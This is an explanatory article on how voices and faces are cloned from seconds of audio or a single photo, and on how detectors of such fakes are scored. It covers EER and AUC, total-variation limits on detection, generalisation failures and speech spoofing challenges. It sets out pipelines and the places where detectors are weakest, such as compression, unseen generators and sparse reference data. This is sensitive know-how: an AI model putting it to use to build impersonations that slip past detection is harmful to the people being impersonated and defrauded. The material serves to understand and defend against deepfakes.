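# How well detection keeps pace with voice and face cloning from little data

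## Cloning a voice or face from little data, and how detectors are scored

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Face cloning produces synthetic pictures or videos that look like a particular person. Film studios use these tools to dub actors, streamers use them to appear as avatars, and patients who have lost their voice can use them to speak in it again. The same tools let one person impersonate another. Researchers and companies have also built detectors, which are models that take a recording and return a score for how likely it is to be synthetic.

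In 2016, a prototype voice-cloning system needed about twenty minutes of a person's speech. Current systems work from three seconds of speech or one photograph. *Low-data cloning* means imitating a particular person from seconds of speech or from one or a few images. The *reference clip* is the recording or picture of that person, and the *generator* is the model that produces the synthetic speech, image or video.

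*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of voice cloning by what they do to the generator for each new person. Speaker adaptation retrains a speech model on a limited amount of the person's speech. Few-shot cloning adapts the model with seconds to a few minutes of speech. Zero-shot cloning leaves the model unchanged and gives it a clip of the person's speech as input. Most of the systems described below are zero-shot, which matters for detection because a zero-shot generator is the same program for every victim.

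### From twenty minutes to three seconds

Adobe demonstrated VoCo in November 2016 but never released it. After processing roughly twenty minutes of a person's speech, the software let an editor type words the person had never said and hear them in that person's voice.

Two papers from 2018 reduced the amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice to seconds. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018), from the Chinese company Baidu, compared two methods. One fine-tuned a multi-speaker model on the new voice. The other trained a separate network to infer a numerical description of the voice, which the speech model then took as an extra input. Fine-tuning produced speech that was slightly more natural and slightly closer to the target voice, but the second method took far less time and memory, and zero-shot cloning developed from it.

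A few months later, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2018) described a system that cloned voices from single clips of about five seconds, with no transcript. Listeners rated the speech on a scale from 1 to 5. For voices that were not in the training data, the cloned speech scored 4.1 or 4.2 for naturalness, against 4.4 to 4.5 for real recordings. It was less convincing as a match to the speaker, scoring 3.28 for likeness on the cleaner of two test sets, where two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67.

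Microsoft's VALL-E closed much of that gap in January 2023 and cut the clip needed to three seconds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, trained it on 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers, whereas earlier systems had used at most 600 hours. Training on so many voices allowed the model to imitate a new one from a short sample. On one of the two test sets, listeners rated its output slightly more natural than the real recordings.

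Three seconds has remained the usual advertised minimum ever since. What has moved is speed, quality and access:

- In January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, presented three-second cloning in ten languages, after training on more than five million hours of speech. The fastest version produces its first sound within a tenth of a second. Anyone may download the model.
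- Mistral's model, the subject of *Voxtral TTS* (2026), followed in March, also with downloadable weights. It accepts clips of 3 to 30 seconds. In blind comparisons of cloned voices, native speakers preferred it to a commercial product, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, in 68.4% of cases.
- In November 2026 Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, released a cloning model that runs in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air, together with its training code.

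The last of these removes a point of control. A company that sells cloning as an online service can ask for proof of consent, keep logs or refuse a customer, but it can't do any of this once the model runs on the customer's own phone.

### How a voice generator uses the clip

A voice generator turns the reference clip into numbers, predicts the acoustics of the new sentence from those numbers and the text, and converts the predicted acoustics into a waveform. Systems differ in how they do each step, which matters for detection because detectors look for the traces these steps leave.

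The older way to represent the clip is a *speaker embedding*, a list of a few hundred numbers that summarises a voice. Jia and colleagues computed it with a network trained for speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They trained it on 36 million short voice-search recordings from 18,000 people. Training made embeddings of the same speaker more alike and those of different speakers less alike, so the numbers reflect differences between speakers and are largely unaffected by the words and background noise. To clone a voice, the network slides a 0.8-second window along the clip, computes an embedding at each position and averages the results.

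A second network, the synthesiser, then takes the text and the embedding and predicts a mel spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 12.5 milliseconds. A third network, the *vocoder*, turns the chart into sound, one sample at a time. The parameters of all three networks stay fixed when the system clones a new voice.

VALL-E replaced both the embedding and the spectrogram with the codes of a *neural codec*. A neural codec is a learned compressor whose encoder turns audio into a short series of discrete codes and whose decoder turns the codes back into audio. Engineers developed such codecs to transmit genuine speech. Wang and colleagues used EnCodec, which reduces 24,000 samples per second to 75 frames per second and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from 1,024 entries. Ten seconds of speech, or 240,000 samples, become 750 × 8 = 6,000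 codes, and the three-second reference clip becomes 225 × 8 = 1,800. The first code in each frame gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects part of the error that the earlier ones left.

Once speech is a series of codes, cloning becomes a problem of continuation, of the kind that text models solve. Write *x* for the text, *C̃* for the codes of the reference clip and *C* for the codes of the new speech, with *C*₁ to *C*₈ as its eight layers. VALL-E factors the probability of the new codes like this:

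p(*C* | *x*, *C̃*) = p(*C*₁ | *x*, *C̃*₁) × p(*C*₂ | *C*₁, *x*, *C̃*) × … × p(*C*₈ | *C*₁ … *C*₇, *x*, *C̃*)

One transformer produces the first layer frame by frame, as if the speaker in the clip had kept talking. A second transformer fills in the other seven layers one layer at a time, which is much faster. The codec's decoder then converts the table into a waveform. Because the codes describe everything audible in the clip, VALL-E also carried over the emotional tone and the echo of the room.

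Many recent systems add *flow matching*, a relative of the diffusion models that generate images. A flow-matching model starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a plausible result, having learned in training which way to move from any point. *Voxtral TTS* describes one such system. Its codec works at 12.5 frames per second, and each frame holds one "semantic" token, which mostly captures what the person is saying, and 36 acoustic values, which capture how it sounds. A large transformer reads the clip's frames and then the text, and predicts the semantic token of the next frame. A small flow-matching network then uses the transformer's internal state to turn noise into the 36 acoustic values in eight steps. The system repeats this for every frame, and the codec's decoder converts the frames into sound.

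Generators with the same name can produce the final audio in different ways. One branch of Qwen3-TTS generates a mel spectrogram by flow matching and passes it to a vocoder, while the other predicts sixteen layers of codec tokens and needs only a small decoder. A detector that has learned the vocoder's traces may not recognise the codec decoder's output.

Designers still disagree about whether to give the model an embedding, the clip itself or both. *TTSonic* (2026) treats the two as complementary, using the embedding for overall identity and a spectrogram of the clip for fine local detail. The Qwen Team offers each route separately and recommends the clip with its transcript for preserving prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Beyond the Benchmark*, an independent test of both routes on audiobook readings, meetings, acted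 emotion and air-traffic radio. The clip gave closer timbre when it was clean (80.2 against 61.5 points on the audiobooks), but the embedding gave closer prosody on all four. Their results may differ from the Qwen Team's advice because they took the voice from one utterance and the text from another, as a real user would, so the model could not copy the rhythm from a recording of the same sentence.

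Clark and colleagues also compared the two, and their embedding scored 81.2 out of 100 on speaker similarity, against 69.8 for raw clips. The comparison favors the embedding because they had briefly trained it with the target recording itself as the reference, which they acknowledge raises similarity scores. They also expect raw clips to do well in larger models.

### How much a longer clip helps

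An impersonator can start with three seconds of speech, but can do better than that. The broadest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, whose benchmark, RVCBench, tests how well voice cloning works outside clean laboratory conditions. They took recordings from eight public collections and paired reference clips with new texts, so that a model could not succeed by remembering a familiar pair. They then ran the resulting 14,370 test items, covering 204 speakers, through 18 openly available generators. The tests cover unusual inputs (accents, badly formatted text, scripts from scam calls), demanding output (long passages, emotion, other languages), processing after generation (compression, telephone bandwidth) and degraded or altered reference clips (noise, other speakers, perturbations added to protect against cloning). A speaker-similarity score measures how closely the clone resembles the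 speaker, and mel-cepstral distortion measures how much the clone's spectrum differs from that of real speech.

Distortion generally falls sharply and speaker similarity rises steeply as the reference clip grows from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12. After that the gains become small, though CosyVoice, Higgs and MGM-Omni, which are among the stronger models, keep improving with longer clips. StyleTTS2 and OZSpeech gain little similarity at any length. The 8 to 12 seconds is read from curves for one collection of audiobook speech, so it is better treated as a range for clean recordings than as a constant.

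Comparing this with 2018 shows where the limit lies. Jia and colleagues had listeners rate clones from clips of different lengths:

| Length of clip | Likeness (1–5) | Naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.85 | 4.28 |
| 2 seconds | 3.17 | 4.26 |
| 3 seconds | 3.31 | 4.18 |
| 5 seconds | 3.28 | 4.20 |
| 10 seconds | 3.18 | 4.16 |

Likeness stopped rising after three to five seconds of audio. Jia and colleagues attributed this to the embedding, which is too small to hold more about a voice, however long the recording. Systems that process the clip itself don't have this limit. For one such Turkish system, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 30 seconds worked best, as described in their company report, *Alania-2*. They also found that a small add-on to the model, trained on the person's voice in about two minutes, raised likeness well above instant cloning. Fine-tuning,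 the older method, therefore remains an option for anyone with a little more audio and time.

Very short clips also make some generators unreliable. Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word in the transcript that accompanied the reference clip. With three-word transcripts, 65% of the outputs showed signs of repeated or invented words, compared with fewer than 20% when the transcript was longer than eight words. An impersonator who doesn't have to hold a live conversation can generate several versions and keep the best.

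### From one photograph to a moving face

For faces the minimum is a single image, and three techniques use it in different ways.

*Face swapping* puts the face from the photograph onto someone in existing footage. By the definition in *VFace* (2026), identity comes from the photograph, while pose, expression, lighting and background stay as they were. VFace extends tools for swapping faces in still images to video without any retraining. For live use, the more telling system is StreamingSwap, by Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*. It works as follows:

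1. An encoder compresses the footage, a mask that marks the face, and the photograph into grids of numbers much smaller than the original pixels.
2. The system discards everything except an enlarged region around the face, and starts the new face as random noise.
3. A flow-matching transformer turns the noise into a face over several steps. It takes identity from the photograph and everything else from the footage.
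4. A soft-edged mask blends the new face back into the compressed footage, and a decoder restores the pixels.
5. The system moves on to the next short run of frames, keeping the last few as context so that the face does not flicker.

StreamingSwap is fast because it works only on the face. In a trial on an earlier swapping model, cutting the processed area to 39% of the frame reduced computation to a quarter and left quality mostly intact. StreamingSwap runs at 20 frames per second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for up to ten minutes, long enough for many video calls.

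Luo and colleagues found that the usual training objective is barely sensitive to whose face is in the picture, because expression, pose and light account for most of what a viewer sees. It penalized a slight blur as much as a visibly wrong identity. They therefore added a second objective that runs the output through a face-recognition network and rewards a match with the photograph.

*Portrait animation* makes the face in the photograph copy the movements of an impersonator sitting in front of a camera. *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming* (Li, Pun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses one network to extract appearance from the photograph and others to extract motion from each camera frame. To move the head, the system applies the scale, rotation and position of the impersonator's head to a set of three-dimensional points that describe the shape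 of the photographed face. A separate code represents the finer facial movements. A diffusion model, which like flow matching works from noise towards an image, then renders the frame. Earlier diffusion systems mostly took more than twenty steps to do this. Li and colleagues noticed that the first step already determines layout and movement, and trained their model to finish in four. With that and other changes, it ran 7 to 22 times faster than earlier diffusion methods.

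In *image-to-video generation*, the model also generates the body, clothes and room around the face. It produces whole new frames from the photograph and a description or some other signal about what should happen. Each new stretch of video builds on the previous one, so the person can drift, gradually ceasing to look like the photograph. *Knot Forcing* (2025) counters this by keeping the model's internal record of the photograph available throughout and by overlapping consecutive stretches. It generates talking portraits in real time on consumer hardware, with no fixed limit on length.

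A single model can now generate both voice and video. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes how one extra layer and comparatively little training let a video generator produce speech in the voice of a short reference recording. On 674 pairings of speaker and text, the model scored higher for likeness than five dedicated voice-cloning systems.

### Who gains from the smaller clip

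The main effect of cloning from little data is that almost anyone can become a victim. Twenty minutes of clear speech is available mainly for people who give interviews, lecture or record podcasts, but a voicemail greeting or the first sentence of an answered call provides the three seconds needed to clone a voice. One profile picture is enough to clone a face.

Cloning a voice from less audio does not necessarily make the fake easier to miss. The reference clip determines which voice the generator produces, but the waveform still comes from the same vocoder or codec decoder, with the same parameters whether the clip lasts three seconds or thirty. If that last stage leaves a regularity in the sound, it leaves it in every clone. Jia and colleagues saw something similar in 2018. When they plotted embeddings of real and cloned speech, each person's clones lay next to that person's real recordings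 but formed a distinct cluster. Their comparison of clip lengths also supports this, since a one-second clip made the voice less like the target but no less natural.

That was an early system, and newer ones leave fainter traces. The improvement came from more training data, better decoders and better training targets, all of which the developer supplies. In face swapping, for example, developers lack genuine before-and-after pairs, so they make training pairs with older swapping software. A model trained to imitate those swapped videos would learn their flaws too, so Luo and colleagues follow recent practice and use the swapped video as the input and the real footage as the target. This removes a source of traces however many pictures of the victim are available. Systems have come to need shorter clips and to produce cleaner output in the same years, often in the same models, so it is easy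 to mistake one change for the cause of the other.

Scarce data does hurt the defence in one way. Someone who doubts a recording can compare it with genuine recordings of the supposed speaker. Thousands of hours are on file for a head of government, but there may be only a few clips of a private person, possibly the same ones the impersonator used.

Overall voice similarity is of little use for detecting clones, because developers optimise for it. Clark and colleagues rewarded their model during training for its score on the same similarity measure they later reported. Its best clones averaged 81.2 on that measure, compared with 73.8 for genuine second recordings of the same people. A family member's real voicemail could therefore score lower than a fake. StreamingSwap's face-recognition objective creates the same problem for anyone comparing a face on screen with a photograph.

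Clones copy a speaker's habits less well. Baroudi and colleagues found that the Qwen clones reproduced the general pitch range of men and women well, but each clone strayed from the pitch of the specific speaker being copied. Listeners also complained that the clones kept a steady pace, whereas real people speed up and slow down. To use these differences, a defender has to know how the person's speech normally varies with mood, topic and telephone, which a handful of short clips cannot show. Defending most people therefore requires detectors that look for traces of the generator and need no information about the speaker.

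### What a detector returns and how to score it

Such a detector returns a number, and somebody has to choose the *threshold* that separates fake from genuine. AASIST, a widely used open speech detector, processes about four seconds of audio in Baroudi and colleagues' setup and computes one value for "spoof", the field's word for a fake, and one for "genuine". Its built-in rule labels the clip a fake whenever the spoof value is larger, which amounts to a threshold of zero on the difference between the two values.

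At any threshold, a detector can make two kinds of error: it can pass a fake as genuine (a *missed fake*) or flag a genuine recording as fake (a *false alarm*). Papers related to ASVspoof, the main series of competitions for speech detectors, instead treat genuine speech as the thing to find, so they call a missed fake a "false alarm" and a flagged genuine recording a "miss".

Suppose a detector scores twenty clips from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more likely fake. Ten are fakes and ten are genuine:

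- Fakes: 97, 94, 90, 86, 81, 74, 66, 58, 45, 22
- Genuine: 70, 61, 49, 38, 33, 27, 19, 14, 9, 5

With a threshold of 50, the detector flags every clip that scores 50 or more. It misses the fakes at 45 and 22, and it raises false alarms on the genuine clips at 70 and 61. Other thresholds exchange one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Missed fakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
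| 40 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 72 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two shares are equal. Here that threshold is 50, and the EER is 20%. A lower EER is better, and a detector that guesses at random has an EER of 50%. In real data the two shares are seldom exactly equal at any threshold, so researchers use the threshold where they are closest or interpolate.

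The *AUC* (area under the curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine clip. The example has 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs. The six highest-scoring fakes each outscore all ten genuine clips, which gives 60 pairs in the right order. The other four fakes, at 66, 58, 45 and 22, outscore nine, eight, seven and four genuine clips respectively, which adds 28. The total is 88, so the AUC is 0.88. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

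Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they can overstate how well a detector works in real use. If a poor telephone line halved every score in the example, the order would stay the same, so the EER would still be 20% and the AUC 0.88. But with the threshold left at 50, the detector would flag nothing and miss all ten fakes. Neither figure measures *calibration*, which determines whether a threshold set in advance still works on new data.

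Neither figure reflects how rare fakes are. Suppose a detector with an EER of 5% operates at that threshold on 10,000 calls, 10 of which are fake. It will catch nine or ten of the fakes but also flag about 500 genuine callers. An operator would normally raise the threshold and accept more missed fakes, so customers may experience an error rate far from the published one.

An EER can also describe performance on a task other than detection. Jia and colleagues reported an EER of 5.08%, but it came from a speaker-verification system, used to determine whose voice was in a recording. There, a low EER means that the generator succeeded in making clones that passed for the right person.

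Even within fake detection, the equal error rate (EER) depends on both the detector and the clips it is tested on. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on the output of their 18 generators, and the median EER ranged from 0.67% for the easiest generator to 41.33% for the hardest.

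## What theory says about the limits of detection

The wide gap in EER between the easiest and hardest generators in Jin and colleagues' benchmark could have two causes. The hardest generator may produce speech nearly identical to real speech, or the detectors may rely on traces that this generator doesn't leave. Statistical theory helps separate these explanations because it describes the best possible detector for a given generator. Most of the theory comes from work on text and still images, but the central inequalities hold for any kind of recording.

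### Detection as a choice between two distributions

Think of each recording as a random draw from a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible recording. Genuine speech has one distribution, *G*, and the output of a generator has another, *S*. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) sets detection out as a hypothesis test: given one recording, decide which of the two distributions it came from. How well anyone can do this depends on how much the distributions overlap. The usual measure is the *total variation distance* (TV):

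TV(*G*, *S*) = max over *A* of |*G*(*A*) − *S*(*A*)| = ½ ∑ |*G*(*x*) − *S*(*x*)|

*A* is any set of recordings, *G*(*A*) is the probability that a genuine recording falls in that set, and the sum is over all possible recordings *x*. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose every recording shows one of four patterns of fine detail:

| Pattern | Genuine recordings | Synthetic recordings | Difference |
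|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| B | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| C | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| D | 10% | 25% | +15 |

The absolute differences add up to 40 percentage points, and TV is half of that, or 0.2. The best rule flags C and D, the patterns that are more common among fakes. It misses 50% of the fakes and raises false alarms on 30% of the genuine recordings. These error rates add up to 80%, which is 1 − TV.

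No other rule has a lower total of the two error rates. This is Le Cam's lemma. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) restates and proves it. The rule that reaches the minimum compares the probability of the recording under each distribution and picks the distribution that gives the higher probability. The two error rates are equal at the EER, so no detector can have an EER below (1 − TV)/2, or 40% in this example.

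### The ceiling on AUC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for the AUC. At any threshold, the share of fakes caught exceeds the share of genuine items flagged by at most TV, and it can't exceed 100%. Now plot the share of fakes caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. The AUC is the area under that curve. The curve has to stay below a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees and flattens out at 1. The space above this line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so:

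AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Lowest possible EER |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% |

Meeting stricter requirements takes a much larger total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake items. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89 to catch 90% of fakes with false alarms on only 1% of genuine items.

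Even the best detector usually falls short of the ceiling. As *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) explains, the 45-degree line is tangent to the best detector's curve, so the curve may touch it at a single point and run below it everywhere else. In the four-pattern example, the best AUC is about 0.62, compared with a ceiling of 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that a detector can reach the ceiling, but they used a synthetic distribution built for the purpose. The best detector's curve also never falls below the straight lines from the tangent point to the two corners of the plot, so its AUC is at least 1/2 + TV/2, which is 0.60 in the example.

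### Why compression can only reduce the distance

Telephone networks and messaging apps compress the recordings they carry. Suppose compression on a telephone line makes pattern D indistinguishable from pattern A. The merged pattern then appears in 50% of genuine recordings and 55% of synthetic ones, and the total variation distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

The *data-processing inequality* implies that putting genuine and synthetic recordings through the same processing cannot increase the total variation distance between them. For example, anyone who holds the original files could compress them and then run a detector built for compressed files, so any error rates that are possible after compression are also possible before it. The same argument applies to adding noise, resampling and cutting a recording short.

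The inequality applies only when genuine and fake speech undergo the same processing. If a test set contains compressed fakes and uncompressed genuine speech, the compression distinguishes the fakes, and TV can rise. The inequality also concerns only the best possible detector. A particular detector may do better on compressed files if compression removes something that caused errors.

Some estimates of TV have the same problem. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), which deals with face video, bounds TV using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far apart real and generated content are in the features that a fixed neural network extracts. Extracting features is also processing, and it can discard pixel-level detail that distinguishes real videos from fake ones, so a small feature distance does not show that the fakes are undetectable.

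### What many samples add

Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that the ceiling applies to a single sample, while a social media account, for example, offers many. Their proof uses a simple counting rule. Take the patterns that are more common in fakes, C and D in the example, and count how many of *n* independent samples show them. Out of 100 samples, the average is 30 for genuine speech and 50 for synthetic speech, so put the threshold halfway, at 40. The probability of each kind of error is then at most exp(−*n*·TV²/2), and the distance between batches of *n* samples satisfies:

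TV*ₙ* ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−*n*·TV²/2)

With TV = 0.2 and *n* = 100, this gives about 0.73. The best detector's AUC is then at least 0.86, by the floor described above, compared with at most 0.68 for one sample. The formula is conservative. In the four-pattern example, the counting rule makes each kind of error only about 2% of the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the best detector reaches the AUC ceiling, but it generally falls short. Their conclusion still holds, because the AUC floor also approaches 1 as TV does. In their test on text, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two independent passages from the same source instead of one.

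The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance, so halving the distance quadruples the number of samples. At TV = 0.2, the formula gives no better guarantee than the single-sample distance until there are 46 samples.

### Whether the reply holds for a voice recording

Sadasivan and colleagues objected that the sentences of one document are correlated and that more samples are often unavailable. For example, a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times. Both objections apply to speech. If one sample is a four-second window, the length that AASIST processes, 100 samples require nearly seven minutes of speech, and all of them share a speaker, a room, a microphone and a telephone line.

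Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples. They measure the dependence with a number ρ, which is 0 if the samples are independent and 1 if the average of the earlier samples fully determines the expected value of the next. For one recording treated as a single dependent block, their proof works only if ρ is below about TV/2, or 0.1 in the example. Above that, the proof gives no guarantee, however long the recording is. This is a weakness of the proof, and longer recordings may still help. They can't hurt the best detector, because it could ignore everything after the first four seconds.

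It matters more that all the windows in a call share one generator. If that generator is known, this helps detection, because the same decoder leaves the same regularity in every window and the evidence accumulates. If it is unknown, the evidence may never accumulate. Suppose half of all fake calls come from a generator that leaves a clear trace and half from a perfect one. A hundred clips from randomly chosen fake calls would include about fifty with the trace. But a hundred windows from one call all come from the same generator, so half of all fake calls contain no trace, however long they last. The TV between genuine and fake calls therefore cannot exceed 0.5, and the best AUC is 0.75.

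Genuine speech poses a similar problem. If a caller's phone leaves a trace in the audio that resembles a generator's, that trace appears in every window of the call. The argument for combining many samples therefore applies much better to an account that posts hundreds of clips than to a single phone call.

### A limit for generated images

In *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, Agarwal and Varshney (2019) had earlier treated the detection of images from generative adversarial networks (GANs) as a hypothesis test. A GAN trains a generator against a second network, the *discriminator*, which tries to tell the generator's output from real data. They borrowed from robust statistics, the study of estimation from slightly corrupted data, and treated the distribution of real images as a perturbed version of the generated one. Their key quantity is the *oracle error*, OPT, the smallest distance from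 real images that any generator of a given design can reach, even with unlimited training data.

With TV as the distance and *n* pixels in the image, they show that the best test has an overall probability of error of at most:

(1 − OPT²)^(*n*/2)

For an image of one million pixels and an OPT of 0.01, this is about e⁻⁵⁰, or effectively zero. If OPT is 0.001, it is 0.61, which is worse than a coin toss and therefore uninformative. Agarwal and Varshney conclude that if people trusted only very high-resolution images, a generator would have to be extremely accurate to escape detection.

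Despite the paper's title, these formulas put an upper limit on the detector's errors rather than its success. When OPT is small, they no longer guarantee that errors will be low, but they do not show that detection must fail.

The guarantee also assumes that both distributions are known, that the generator has trained on infinitely many images, and that every pixel is an independent draw from the same distribution. Agarwal and Varshney adopted the last assumption to make the test easier. In a real photograph, neighbouring pixels are so alike that a million of them provide far less evidence than a million independent samples. But a model with independent pixels also misses any trace in the relations between pixels. Their extension to patches, such as eyes or hair, gives each patch its own distribution but still assumes that the GAN generates each one independently. They left face swapping,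 where the output depends on the images supplied, to future work, so the formula gives no figure for cloning a face from a photograph.

### The equilibrium argument

A more pessimistic argument starts from how GANs are trained. In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the discriminator learns to estimate the probability that an item is real, and the generator learns to make that estimate wrong. For a fixed generator, the best estimate for an item *x* is *G*(*x*)/(*G*(*x*) + *S*(*x*)). The game reaches its optimum when *S* equals *G*, where the estimate is 0.5 for every item, TV is 0, and no detector can beat chance. The existence of this optimum does not show that generators will reach it.

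The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and adjusts the distributions directly, whereas real training adjusts the weights of a finite network. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that a finite discriminator with *p* parameters cannot reliably distinguish the full distribution of real data from a set of roughly *p*/ε² examples, where ε is the difference one is willing to overlook. A generator could therefore fool its discriminator while producing far too little variety, and a test that looks for repeats might expose it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when a discriminator measures a small distance between two distributions, they may be close or the discriminator may be too weak to detect the difference. A generator that fools the discriminator used in training may still be caught by a separate detector that uses other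 features.

The transformers and flow-matching networks at the core of many recent speech generators don't learn through this game. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, explains why such models sound more human. A model that learns the average way of saying "I like apples" may produce a version that no person would say, while a model that draws at random from the possible ways can produce a plausible one. Drawing from the distribution of human speech would also make the total variation distance (TV) small, but the equilibrium theorem doesn't show how close these models get to that distribution.

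### Known generators and new ones

TV is a maximum over all possible rules, and a detector needs the probabilities under both distributions to apply the best one. The bounds therefore describe how well a detector that knows the generator could do. A detector trained without examples from that generator can do no better than chance even when the bounds allow perfect detection.

In the four-pattern example, a new generator might produce pattern A in 90% of its recordings, B in 10%, and never C or D. Its total variation distance from genuine speech is 0.5, so with a detector designed for it, its fakes would be easier to recognise than the old generator's. But the old detector, which flags C and D, catches none of the new fakes and still falsely flags 30% of genuine recordings.

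Learning theory offers no general guarantee that a detector will work on data unlike its training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes this problem as unsolvable without assumptions about the task. Detectors that train on genuine speech alone and flag anything unusual also face limits. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection of this kind is impossible in general if the familiar and new distributions overlap. Its positive results require further conditions, such as the familiar data filling a convex region that the new data never enter. Genuine speech varies so much across phones, rooms and languages that there is little reason to expect it to meet such conditions.

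*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* applies an upper bound to the error of a detector trained on GAN fakes and used on diffusion fakes. The bound depends on how different the two kinds of fake are in the detector's own features, and on how well any single detector could handle both. When the difference is large, the bound is too loose to guarantee a low error, though the detector may still work.

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, draw the same distinction for speech. They separate gaps in training coverage, which more data can reduce, from overlap between genuine and synthetic speech, which more data cannot remove. Full coverage is difficult because conditions multiply. Ten each of devices, rooms, codecs, languages and generators make 100,000 combinations. They also argue that overlap guarantees some errors for any detector. This is correct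 wherever the distributions overlap, but they do not measure the overlap. Either coverage gaps or overlap could cause the failures on unfamiliar generators that later sections describe.

Knowing the generator may not be enough to detect a clone if the speaker's usual voice is unknown. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that the earlier bounds assume one known human distribution, while a university assessor doesn't know how each student writes. If 10% of students have writing within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the AI's output, a detector that catches 80% of AI texts must falsely flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of genuine work on average. The same inequality would apply to a bank whose callers include people with unusual voices or poor connections.

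### Why the distance for a real generator is unknown

None of these bounds gives the total variation distance (TV) for an actual voice or face generator. Sadasivan and colleagues looked for evidence that TV shrinks as models improve. They sorted the tokens of real web text and of text from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, into five groups, and found that the larger models came closer to the real text. But grouping tokens can only reduce TV or leave it unchanged, so the true distances may be larger and may not have fallen along with the measured ones.

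For raw audio, TV may be close to 1 even when nobody can hear a difference. VALL-E represents ten seconds of speech as 6,000 codes, each with 1,024 possible values. If the decoder always turns the same codes into the same sound, it can produce at most 2^60,000 different recordings of that length, while ten seconds of ordinary 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate allow 2^3,840,000. A genuine recording contains random microphone noise, so it almost certainly won't match any of the decoder's outputs exactly. A detector with access to the decoder could therefore be nearly perfect in principle, but it would have to search an enormous number of code sequences, and a little added noise or a telephone line would destroy the exact match.

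Sadasivan and colleagues answer a similar objection about text. The objection is that a computer makes its "random" choices from a short starting number, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all texts, and TV is almost 1. They reply that no detector could exploit this in a feasible time, and they restate the ceiling with a version of TV that counts only rules a computer can evaluate efficiently.

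People can measure only a lower limit on total variation distance (TV). *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) estimates this limit from the accuracy of a trained classifier. With equal numbers of real and synthetic items, an accuracy of *a* implies a TV of at least 2*a* − 1. Garland stresses that a classifier's failure does not prove that TV is small, because a better one might succeed. Leaving sampling error aside, the median equal error rate (EER) of 0.67% for the easiest generator in Jin and colleagues' benchmark implies a TV of at least 0.98 on those recordings. For the hardest generator, an EER of 41.33% implies only that TV is between 0.17 and 1.

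## Speech spoofing challenges from 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, researchers have compared detectors of fake speech mainly through challenges. The organisers release a training set of genuine and fake recordings with labels, and a development set on which teams can check their detectors. They then release evaluation recordings without labels. Each team returns one score per recording, and the organisers calculate the error rates and rank the teams.

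The evaluation set includes fakes from generators that appear in neither of the other sets. The field calls each method of making fakes an *attack*. These hidden attacks test whether a detector can recognize synthetic speech in general or only speech from the generators in its training data.

### From 2015 to 2021

The longest-running challenge series is ASVspoof, where ASV stands for automatic speaker verification. It grew out of a special session at the 2013 Interspeech conference.

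The first edition, in 2015, covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, which alters a recording of one person to sound like another. The winning system had an average EER of 1.21%, with 0.41% on attacks from the training data and 2.01% on new ones. The 2017 edition covered replayed recordings. The 2019 edition was the first to include fakes from deep neural networks, such as WaveNet and Tacotron, and the best entry for synthetic speech had an EER of 0.22%. In 2021 the organisers added telephone transmission and compression. The best EER was 1.32% for speech sent over telephone networks, but 15.64% in a new task that imitated compressed deepfakes on social media.

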